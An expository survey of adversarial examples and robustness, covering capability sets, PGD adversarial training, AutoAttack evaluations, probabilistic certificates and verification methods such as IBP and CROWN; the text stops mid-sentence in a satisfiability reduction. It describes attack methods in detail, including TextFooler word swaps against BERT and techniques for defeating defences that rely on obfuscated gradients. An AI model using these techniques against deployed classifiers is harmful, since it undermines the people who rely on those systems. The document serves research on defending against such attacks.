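# Adversarial training and probabilistic certificates of robustness against bounded adversaries

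## Bounded adversaries and what a robustness guarantee says

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong output. Battista Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's described the effect independently in 2013, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits Szegedy's group with the name. The two main responses are adversarial training and robustness certificates. Adversarial training feeds a model the most damaging inputs that an attack algorithm can find. It often helps, but the evidence for this is that attacks on the trained model failed. A robustness certificate is a proof, or a proof combined with statistics, that no change from a stated set can alter the model's output. Its value depends on which changes are in the set, and on whether and where the statement involves probability.

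In the best-known adversarial example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then changed the value in that direction by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon.

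*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) attacks text classifiers by replacing words, since text has no pixels to perturb. Its program, TextFooler, deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier's score depends on it, then replaces the most influential words with near-synonyms until the label changes. One film review read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" reversed the sentiment that a recurrent network assigned to it. Across 1,000 such reviews, the attack reduced the network's accuracy from 80.7% to 3.1% by changing about 15% of the words.

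### The capability set

Both attackers worked within limits: tiny changes to each pixel, or near-synonyms only. Write x for the clean input and C(x) for its capability set, meaning everything that the adversary may submit in place of x. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, use the same notation and write the adversary's problem as

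max over x′ ∈ C(x) of d(f(x), f(x′)),

where f is the model and d measures how far apart two outputs are. For a classifier d can simply be 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree, and the model is robust at x when the maximum is 0. For a language model, which produces a distribution over whole texts, nobody has a satisfactory d, and this is one reason why guarantees are harder to formulate there.

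The main forms of capability set are these:

| Form | What the set contains |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ ball | Inputs in which no entry differs from x by more than ε |
| ℓ₂ ball | Inputs within ordinary straight-line distance ε of x |
| ℓ₁ ball | Inputs whose absolute changes add up to at most ε |
| ℓ₀ ball | Inputs that differ from x in at most k entries, by any amount |
| Patch | Images with arbitrary content inside one region of limited size, and identical to x elsewhere |
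| Word or token edits | Texts that replace, insert or delete a limited number of words or tokens, often with a list of allowed substitutes |
| Training-label changes | Training sets that differ from the original set D in at most k labels |
| Distribution shift | Data distributions Q within some distance τ of the original distribution P |

Most of the literature uses ℓp balls, on the assumption that a small enough change cannot alter what a picture shows, so a changed label must be an error. In a photograph, an ℓ₂ distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

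Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that this family of sets is "highly limited" and a poor match for real attacks. They defend it because a model that fails against ℓp changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. That seems a good reason to run attacks inside ℓp balls, but it is a weaker reason to certify on them. As Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, a model that withstands ℓp changes may still fail against realistic ones. They point out that the size of the change may not matter at all for malicious software, because the attacker can rewrite the program freely as long as it still does its damage.

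*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) gives the example of stickers on traffic signs. Modeling this attack requires a patch set, in which pixels under the sticker can take any value and the rest of the image stays the same. A proof of robustness to changes of up to 0.007 per pixel does not cover such an attack.

With word edits, the difficulty is deciding which ones belong in the set. Jin and colleagues drew substitutes from a word's 50 nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, kept only those with the same part of speech, and required a separate model to score the altered sentence as close to the original. Human judges gave the altered film reviews an average similarity of 0.91, on a scale where 1 means similar and 0 dissimilar. But in *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate individual substitutions made by four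 methods of attacking BERT, a widely used language model, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the judges rated, since a sentence can still be a negative review after one of its words is replaced with the wrong one. The dispute matters for certificates either way. A set that is too wide contains texts whose correct labels differ, so a model that gives one answer across the whole set will get some of them wrong.

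Label changes and distribution shifts do not change the test input x. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists control over training data as a separate attacker capability, and distinguishes attackers who can alter labels from those who cannot. A certificate against label changes has the form "for all D′ in C(D), the model trained on D′ gives x the same label as the model trained on D". A certificate against distribution shift guarantees that, for all Q in C(P), the model's average error under Q stays below some bound, but it guarantees nothing about any particular input.

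### Goals, knowledge and computing power

The permitted changes are one part of a threat model, the list of assumptions behind a claim that a system is secure. Another part is the adversary's goal. Carlini and colleagues distinguish an attacker who accepts any wrong label from one who wants a particular wrong label. In malware detection, for instance, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) separates attacks on a single decision from attacks on a classifier's overall performance.

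An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, to black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues worked white-box because they needed gradients. TextFooler is black-box and needed an average of 126 queries to the recurrent network on the film reviews. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists a query budget, computational resources and a time limit as assumptions to state alongside knowledge.

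The outcome of an attack test depends on the threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models, because the success rate of a targeted backdoor measures a different risk from that of a patch that only degrades performance.

Of these assumptions, a certificate normally keeps only the one about permitted changes. Its core statement is "for all x′ in C(x), f(x′) = f(x)", which does not depend on how an attacker finds x′. The certificate therefore holds even against an attacker who has the weights, the training data and unlimited computing time, and it covers every goal that requires a changed label. This fits Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

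The rule allows a defence to use fresh randomness. Carlini and colleagues accept a defence that draws new noise for every query from a distribution the attacker knows. They reject one that adds a single fixed random vector to the network's output, because an attacker could work out the vector and subtract it.

Without the other assumptions, the guarantee depends entirely on C(x). An attacker can still harm the system with a change outside this set without making the certificate false.

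### Certificates, radii and certified accuracy

A classifier f is robust at x on C when f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ ∈ C(x). A certification method A takes the classifier, the input and the set, and returns either "certified" or "not certified". Two properties describe it:

- Soundness: if A(f, x, C) = certified, then f is robust at x on C.
- Completeness: if f is robust at x on C, then A(f, x, C) = certified.

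Soundness and completeness are each trivial to obtain alone, since a method that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. In practice researchers keep soundness, because a certificate means nothing without it, and give up completeness for speed. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a systematic review of certified robustness, that complete verification of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete, which in practice limits it to small models. When an incomplete method fails to certify an input, the input may be vulnerable, or the method may be too crude to prove that it is safe.

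Let T(x) be the true robust radius, the ℓp distance from x to the nearest input with a different label, and let R(x) be the certified radius, the radius of the largest ℓp ball around x that the method can certify. Soundness means R(x) ≤ T(x). An attack that finds a label change at distance a shows that T(x) ≤ a. Certificates therefore give lower bounds on T(x) and attacks give upper bounds, and the gap between them can be wide.

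Certified accuracy at radius ε turns this into a score for a whole test set of n labelled inputs:

CA(ε) = (1/n) × the number of i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and R(xᵢ) ≥ ε.

An image counts towards certified accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly and the method proves that the classification is stable. Correctness is a separate requirement because a certificate shows only stability, and a stable answer can be wrong. Suppose that a method certifies 60 of 100 correctly classified test images at some radius, while the best available attacks at that radius leave 75 still correct. The number of images on which the model is correct and robust is between 60 and 75. A better attack could lower the 75, which is the empirical robust accuracy, and a better proof could only raise the 60.

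### A linear classifier worked by hand

Most of these definitions are hard to compute for a neural network but easy for a linear classifier. For example, suppose a classifier takes two inputs, computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and uses the sign of the score as the label. At x = (1, 1) the score is 2, so the label is positive. An adversary who adds δ = (δ₁, δ₂) to x changes the score to 2 + 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, and must lower it by 2 to reach the boundary.

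Under an ℓ₂ limit, the adversary's best perturbation points opposite the weight vector. Each unit of distance in that direction lowers the score by the length of the weight vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the certified radius is 2/5. The perturbation (−0.24, −0.32) just reaches the boundary. Cohen and colleagues give the general formula for linear classifiers, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the adversary can lower both inputs by ε. The score then falls by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the radius is 2/7, or about 0.286. In general, the score can fall by at most ε‖w‖₁, the limit times the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ₁ limit, the adversary does best to change only the input with the larger weight, so the radius is 2/4. Under an ℓ₀ limit, no certificate is possible even for one changed entry, because a large enough change to either input will flip the label.

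The same classifier at the same input has certified radii of 0.4 in ℓ₂, 0.286 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ₁, and has no certificate in ℓ₀. A larger radius in one norm is not necessarily a stronger guarantee than a smaller radius in another. The ℓ∞ square of half-width 2/7 has a corner at Euclidean distance 0.404 from x, outside the ℓ₂ disc of radius 0.4, while the perturbation (−0.39, 0) lies inside the disc and outside the square, so neither certificate implies the other. A radius therefore means little unless its norm is given.

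The same arithmetic explains much of the panda example. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ change of ε can move a linear score by εmn, where n is the number of weights and m is their average size. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They tested this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

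### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

The linear certificates are deterministic, but many of the guarantees available for large models involve chance. Authors use "probabilistic" for statements in which chance enters at quite different places.

One place is the method's own sampling. Randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input, cannot compute the vote exactly and has to estimate it from random draws. Its guarantee has the form

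for every x: Pr over the method's draws [ it certifies radius R at x, and some δ with ‖δ‖ < R changes the label ] ≤ α.

For every input, with probability at least 1 − α over the random draws, the guarantee holds for all perturbations within the bound. The probability is only over the draws, so the claim about the attacker is still worst-case. Li and colleagues require the randomness to be independent of the input. Cohen and colleagues set the failure probability α to 0.001 and used 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

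This α applies to each input separately, so the expected number of false certificates over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, could be as high as ten. It bounds the chance that the method will issue a false certificate, which is different from the chance that a certificate already issued is false. If an input is vulnerable at the stated radius, any certificate issued for it at that radius is false, however small α is.

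Chance can also replace the attacker. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose that a model should withstand most perturbations, with a tolerance ρ for the rest. Their argument is that a few rare perturbations account for much of the accuracy that worst-case training gives up. Stated for stability of the label, the property is

at a given x: Pr over δ drawn from μ [ f(x + δ) = f(x) ] ≥ 1 − ρ,

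where μ is a chosen distribution over the capability set, often the uniform one. If the property holds for every input, the order is: for all inputs, with probability at least 1 − ρ over perturbations. The final "for all perturbations" has gone. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the quantity as the proportion of all possible perturbations that are not adversarial examples. Even at ρ = 0 the condition is slightly weaker than worst-case robustness, since it ignores failures on a set of probability zero.

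Widening the linear classifier's ℓ∞ limit from 2/7 to 0.3 lets the label change in a small triangle in one corner of the square, about 0.12% of its area. The classifier meets a tolerance of 1%, but an attacker can still change the label by choosing a perturbation in that triangle.

Random testing is bad at finding such corners. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs one time in a billion. Training against random noise also gave little protection in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits. A network trained with random noise misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, compared with 17.9% for one trained on adversarial examples.

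Estimating the share of failing perturbations usually requires sampling too, so the guarantee again includes α in addition to ρ. *ProCerDCL* (2026) uses sampling to test whether compiler optimisation has altered a model's behaviour. It states that a positive verdict permits rare violations, holds for one specified distribution and does not imply worst-case robustness. Other formulations are harder to interpret. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) tabulates one in which the probability that the failing share exceeds a tolerance κ must be at most α, but the outer probability has no subscript to show what it ranges over.

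The remaining place for chance is the choice of input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces an expensive certificate with a cheap proxy, and uses calibration data to control how often the proxy approves an input that is not robust. In symbols, with S for the calibration data and X for a future input,

Pr over S and X [ the method certifies X, and some x′ ∈ C(X) changes the label ] ≤ β.

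Here, with probability at least 1 − β over calibration data and future inputs, either the method declines to certify or its certificate holds for all allowed perturbations. The guarantee is still worst-case over perturbations, but it is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over future inputs rather than for every input. With a β of 1%, every member of a class that makes up 1% of the data could receive a false certificate. The guarantee also assumes that future inputs resemble the calibration data, and an attacker who can choose which clean input to perturb can violate this assumption because that input is not drawn at random.

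The probability in "probabilistic robustness" can be over inputs or over perturbations. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) uses the phrase in both senses, first for a definition by Mangal and co-workers (inputs) and two sentences later for a method called PROVEN (perturbations).

Some results combine several kinds of chance in one line. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) starts from certificates for single examples, each of which guarantees success on at least a share 1 − φ of random perturbations. If s out of m calibration examples receive one, then with probability at least 1 − ψ over the draw of those examples,

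Pr over new examples and perturbations [ success ] ≥ (1 − φ) × max{0, s/m − √(ln(2/ψ) / 2m)}.

If 900 of 1,000 examples are certified, with φ = 0.01 and ψ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.043 and the bound is roughly 0.85. This means, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds on a random perturbation of a random example at least roughly 85% of the time, but it doesn't limit what an adversary could do to any particular example.

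## What attack tests show about adversarially trained models

Adversarial training began as a way to enlarge the training set with adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recast it as an optimisation problem, and most later work starts from their version. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on average, where the loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each training example with the worst loss anywhere in its capability set:

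min over θ of E over (x, y) [ max over x′ ∈ C(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

The adversary solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. A network that brought the whole expression close to zero would be robust on almost every input, whatever algorithm the attacker used. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly during training, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks over C(x), so in practice trainers estimate it with an attack algorithm.

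### Projected gradient descent

The usual choice of attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image x, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, holding the weights fixed.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in whichever direction increases the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, clip it back to that limit. This is the projection.
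5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and submit the final image.

One round is xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))], where Π is the clipping. The change that made the model label the panda a gibbon came from FGSM (fast gradient sign method), which takes a single step of size ε from the clean image.

The linear classifier from earlier has score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and here each input can change by up to 0.3 from the point (1, 1). If PGD starts at (1.1, 0.8), where the score is 1.5, and uses steps of 0.2, the first step leads to (0.9, 0.6), because lowering either input lowers the score. The projection then moves this point back into the allowed range, to (0.9, 0.7), where the score is 0.5. The second step, after projection, ends at the corner (0.7, 0.7), where the score is −0.1 and the label has changed. With a linear score, PGD always reaches the maximum loss if it takes enough steps.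 In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, and PGD may end at a local maximum where the loss is lower.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 and ran the attack for seven steps of 2 levels each. They then updated the weights on the attacked images as if they were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this when the function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds here, and they justify the method in practice by the steady fall in adversarial loss during training. Each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual, because it needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the weights.

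The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. All three attacks were run on the same network, so the differences between these three figures come entirely from the attacks.

### Why the attack gives only a lower bound

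The image that an attack returns, x_adv, is one member of C(x), so its loss cannot exceed the maximum over the set:

L(θ, x_adv, y) ≤ max over x′ ∈ C(x) of L(θ, x′, y).

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) explains that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the maximum loss over C(x). The maximum can be large even when this bound is small, so a falling training loss doesn't prove that the loss is low at points the attack missed. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound, and a small upper bound guarantees a small maximum. Testing with attacks has the same limitation as adversarial training. A failed attack on x shows only that the network is correct at the points the attack visited, and C(x) contains vastly more points than any attack can visit.

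Adversarial training can even widen the gap between a network's accuracy against weak attacks and its accuracy against strong ones. Networks trained on FGSM examples are prone to what De Palma and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against FGSM stays high while accuracy against PGD drops to about 0%. The training loss keeps falling, so it doesn't reveal the failure.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD leaves a much smaller gap. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images. The runs ended at local maxima of the loss that were far apart but had nearly equal values, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. This is decent evidence about gradient methods on the networks they examined, but weaker evidence about attacks in general,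 because all the runs rely on the same gradients, and misleading gradients would misdirect every run.

### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Misleading gradients turned out to be common. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) studied ten methods that try to detect adversarial inputs instead of classifying them correctly. Attacks with a suitable loss function bypassed all ten. Many of the detectors missed adversarial examples even when the attacker did not know a detector was there.

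A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients": their design made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

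Thermometer encoding was one of the seven. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, a step function with no useful gradient. Its inventors wrote a special attack for the encoded images, trained against it, and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues ran the network as designed but used a smooth function in place of the encoding when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30% because the network had been trained on weak attacks. Adversarial training without the encoding achieves higher accuracy under attack.

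Another defence rescaled and padded each image at random. Its inventors had called an attack that accounted for many random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero by averaging the gradient over random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy at the 0.031 radius.

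Each defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of that defence, and by 2020 nearly all authors did this. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected, using existing techniques. The original authors had often reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without fitting it to their own. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

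### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Others thought that at least the minimum standard could be automated. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to the fixed step size and cross-entropy loss that people usually used with PGD. The gradient of this loss rounds to zero when a network is extremely confident, so multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can make this version of PGD nearly useless without changing any label.

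Their remedy, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps, halves the step size when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. They also designed a loss, based on a ratio of score differences, that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The full suite, AutoAttack, has no settings to tune. It runs Auto-PGD with each of the two losses, plus two older attacks: FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

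Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. All but one had lower robust accuracy than reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of a few other models fell to zero.

One of the 49 models shows why a suite needs different kinds of attack. It used an activation function called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and is designed to destroy gradient information. Its reported robust accuracy was 52.4%. FAB failed on every image, so testing with FAB alone would have put robust accuracy at 79.28%, the same as clean accuracy. Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% with the old loss and 32.34% with the new one, Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%, and all four attacks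 together reduced it to 18.50%.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its rules exclude models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop when they classify, since these features often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. The maintainers invite adaptive attacks on the listed models, because developers might otherwise tailor their defences to AutoAttack.

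Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, and a more recent case suggests they were right not to claim more for it. A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere combines predictions from several layers of a network, each of which receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept about 62% accuracy under AutoAttack. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, lowered this figure in stages using techniques that were all years old. They first ran ordinary PGD for 500 steps, which reduced accuracy to 54%. Next they attacked a copy of the model that averaged its predictions in a simpler way and transferred the results to the real one (33%), then averaged gradients over the random noise (28%). More steps, more averaging and a different loss reduced accuracy to 11%.

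### The best current results

The leaders on RobustBench in July 2026, as Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists them, are all adversarially trained networks with an extra processing step called MeanSparse:

| Dataset and radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
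| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones. The newest leaderboard entry dates from 2024. In a 2025 paper that is not on the leaderboard, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a higher clean accuracy of 95.76%.

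Much of the improvement since 2017 seems to come from more data, longer training and larger networks. One of Wu and colleagues' smaller networks reached 56.9% accuracy against forty-step PGD when trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, and 73.8% when images from a generative model replaced 90% of the training data.

Robust models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared each model on the leaderboard with an ordinary network of the same or a related architecture and found an average drop in clean accuracy of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a related architecture, so the averages are approximate. The drop was 3.5 points for the smaller ℓ₂ changes on CIFAR-10.

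### What a failed attack is evidence of

Suppose a thousand attacks on a network all fail. If they were drawn independently from a fixed population of attacks, and the next adversary drew from the same population, one could say with 95% confidence that the next attack has less than a 0.3% chance of success. This is because a thousand attacks from a population with success rate p would all fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.003.

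Neither assumption is reasonable. A thousand runs of PGD share the same loss and the same gradients, so they tend to fail together, and the thousandth failure adds very little evidence to the first hundred. More importantly, the next adversary does not choose an attack at random. Athalye and colleagues point out that the attacker needs only one method that works and can look for it after studying the defence, while the defender has to show that no such method exists. With Ensemble Everything Everywhere, AutoAttack's failures on 62% of the images did not indicate how well an attack tailored to the model would do.

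The test images are at least roughly random draws, so a leaderboard score can be used to estimate how often AutoAttack would fail on new images from the same source. With 10,000 images and an accuracy of 75%, the 95% sampling error is under one percentage point, but the estimate doesn't extend to other attacks.

People who broke dozens of other defences have also tried to break adversarial training, and the first well-known CIFAR-10 network trained this way scored only about three points lower under AutoAttack than in its original tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the method as empirically robust, but says it scales poorly with model size and does not transfer across threat models. This track record is a reason to trust an adversarially trained network more than a new defence. But nobody knows how to convert it into a probability, and it is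 evidence about the method more than about any particular network.

Attack testing is also useful in its own right because it leaves the network and its accuracy unchanged. A score-based attack like Square Attack can test a classifier even if its internals are unknown or it is too large for any proof technique. De Palma and colleagues note that robustness to strong attack suites is generally considered enough for many practical uses, though they doubt it is enough for safety-critical ones.

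A successful attack, unlike a failed one, is conclusive because it produces an image that anybody can check. This helped Zhang and colleagues when one of the defence's inventors found a bug in their first attack that had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images to disk and use a separate program to evaluate the defence on them.

Attack results are most informative alongside a proof. The most robust network that Croce and Hein tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was trained to be easy to certify. It classified 93.96% of the digits correctly under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and its developers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Better attacks could therefore lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. On harder image datasets, the gap between accuracy under the best attacks and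 the best proven accuracy is still much larger.

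## Deterministic proofs computed from a network's weights

Attacks can miss adversarial examples even on a small network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network that classified a handwritten digit as an eight. They ran PGD for 200 steps with ten random restarts, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The network still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight, but an exhaustive search found an image within the same limit that it classified as a two.

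A deterministic certificate rules out such images by calculation from the network's weights. It involves no failure probability α, no tolerance ρ for rare failures and no assumption about where x came from. Every probabilistic guarantee involves at least one of these, so deterministic certificates are the standard for judging the others. Their main drawback is lower accuracy, because they work well only on networks designed or trained to be certifiable.

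### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, or IBP. It computes the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take anywhere in C(x). Most networks in this literature alternate affine layers, which compute weighted sums plus constants, with ReLUs. A ReLU passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). For an ℓ∞ ball, each input entry starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε, and the method then works through the network:

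1. At an affine layer with weights W and constants b, write the incoming intervals as midpoints μ and half-widths r. The outgoing midpoints are Wμ + b and the outgoing half-widths are |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.
2. At a ReLU, apply the ReLU to both ends of the interval. The same rule works for any increasing activation function.
3. At the output, compute the smallest possible lead of the correct class over each other class. If every lead is positive, issue a certificate.

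This calculation is exact for a single affine layer, where it gives the same ε‖w‖₁ as the linear classifier worked by hand earlier. It takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues tightened step 3 by merging the last affine layer with the subtraction of scores, because bounding the two scores separately would let a neuron that feeds both take a high value in one bound and a low value in the other.

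IBP is sound because each interval contains every value that its neuron can take, but the intervals are often too wide. Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs,

f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

where a positive score means the correct label and the adversary can choose any x from −1 to 1. The two ReLUs add up to |x|, so the true minimum is 0.5 and the network is robust. With IBP, x and −x both have the interval [−1, 1], so both ReLUs have the interval [0, 1], and the lower bound on the output is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. IBP fails to certify. For the score to fall to −0.5, both ReLUs would have to equal 1 at once, which requires x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. An interval gives the range of one neuron and contains nothing about how that neuron varies with the others. In a deep network these errors compound from layer to layer.

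### Linear bounds

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which keeps track of such relations by bounding neurons with linear functions instead of constants. Suppose that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is "stable": it behaves as a straight line over the whole range and needs no approximation. If l < 0 < u, it is unstable, and CROWN encloses it between two lines. The upper line joins the ends of the graph:

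ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The lower line is z when u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise, because this choice leaves less area between the lines. To find a lower bound on the score, CROWN works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU's coefficient is positive, or its upper line if the coefficient is negative. This produces one linear function of the input that lies below the score everywhere in the ball, and its minimum over the ball has a simple formula.

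In the example both ReLUs have l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Therefore

f(x) ≥ 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = 0.5.

The terms in x cancel and the bound is exact, but this doesn't always happen. The network g(x) = 1.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) also has a minimum of 0.5 on the same interval. CROWN replaces ReLU(x) by 0 and ReLU(2x) by x + 1, which gives g(x) ≥ 0.5 − x. At x = 1 this bound is −0.5, so CROWN fails too.

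CROWN is still fast enough for fairly large networks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues computed a certified radius for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, which need different bounding lines from ReLU.

### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem at x = 0 makes both examples verifiable. On the half from 0 to 1, the second ReLU in f is always zero and the first is at most 1, so even IBP gives a lower bound of 0.5. The other half is symmetric. For g, both ReLUs are zero on the negative half, where the score is 1.5. On the positive half both are stable, and CROWN gives 1.5 + x − 2x = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. IBP still gives −0.5 on this half and would need further splits, which is why verifiers that split problems tend to use tighter bounds.

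Branch and bound turns this into a general algorithm. It computes a lower bound and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise, it picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem by whether that ReLU's input is negative or positive, and bounds each case separately. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear on the remaining piece, and a linear program finds the exact minimum. The algorithm is therefore complete, meaning that it returns either a proof or a counterexample given enough time, but n unstable ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases.

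There is probably no way around the exponential worst case. As Brau and colleagues recount, Guy Katz and co-workers proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, by linking it to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The network f can be used to show how a ReLU network encodes such a formula. Give each variable an input xᵢ between −1 and 1, with 1 for true and −1 for false, and build a score from two kinds of term:

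- For each variable, add 1 − ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(−xᵢ). This is f lowered by 0.5. It is zero if xᵢ is exactly 1 or −1 and positive in between, so it penalises values that are neither true nor false.
- For each condition such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", add ReLU(−1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₃). With true and false values, this is 2 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds.

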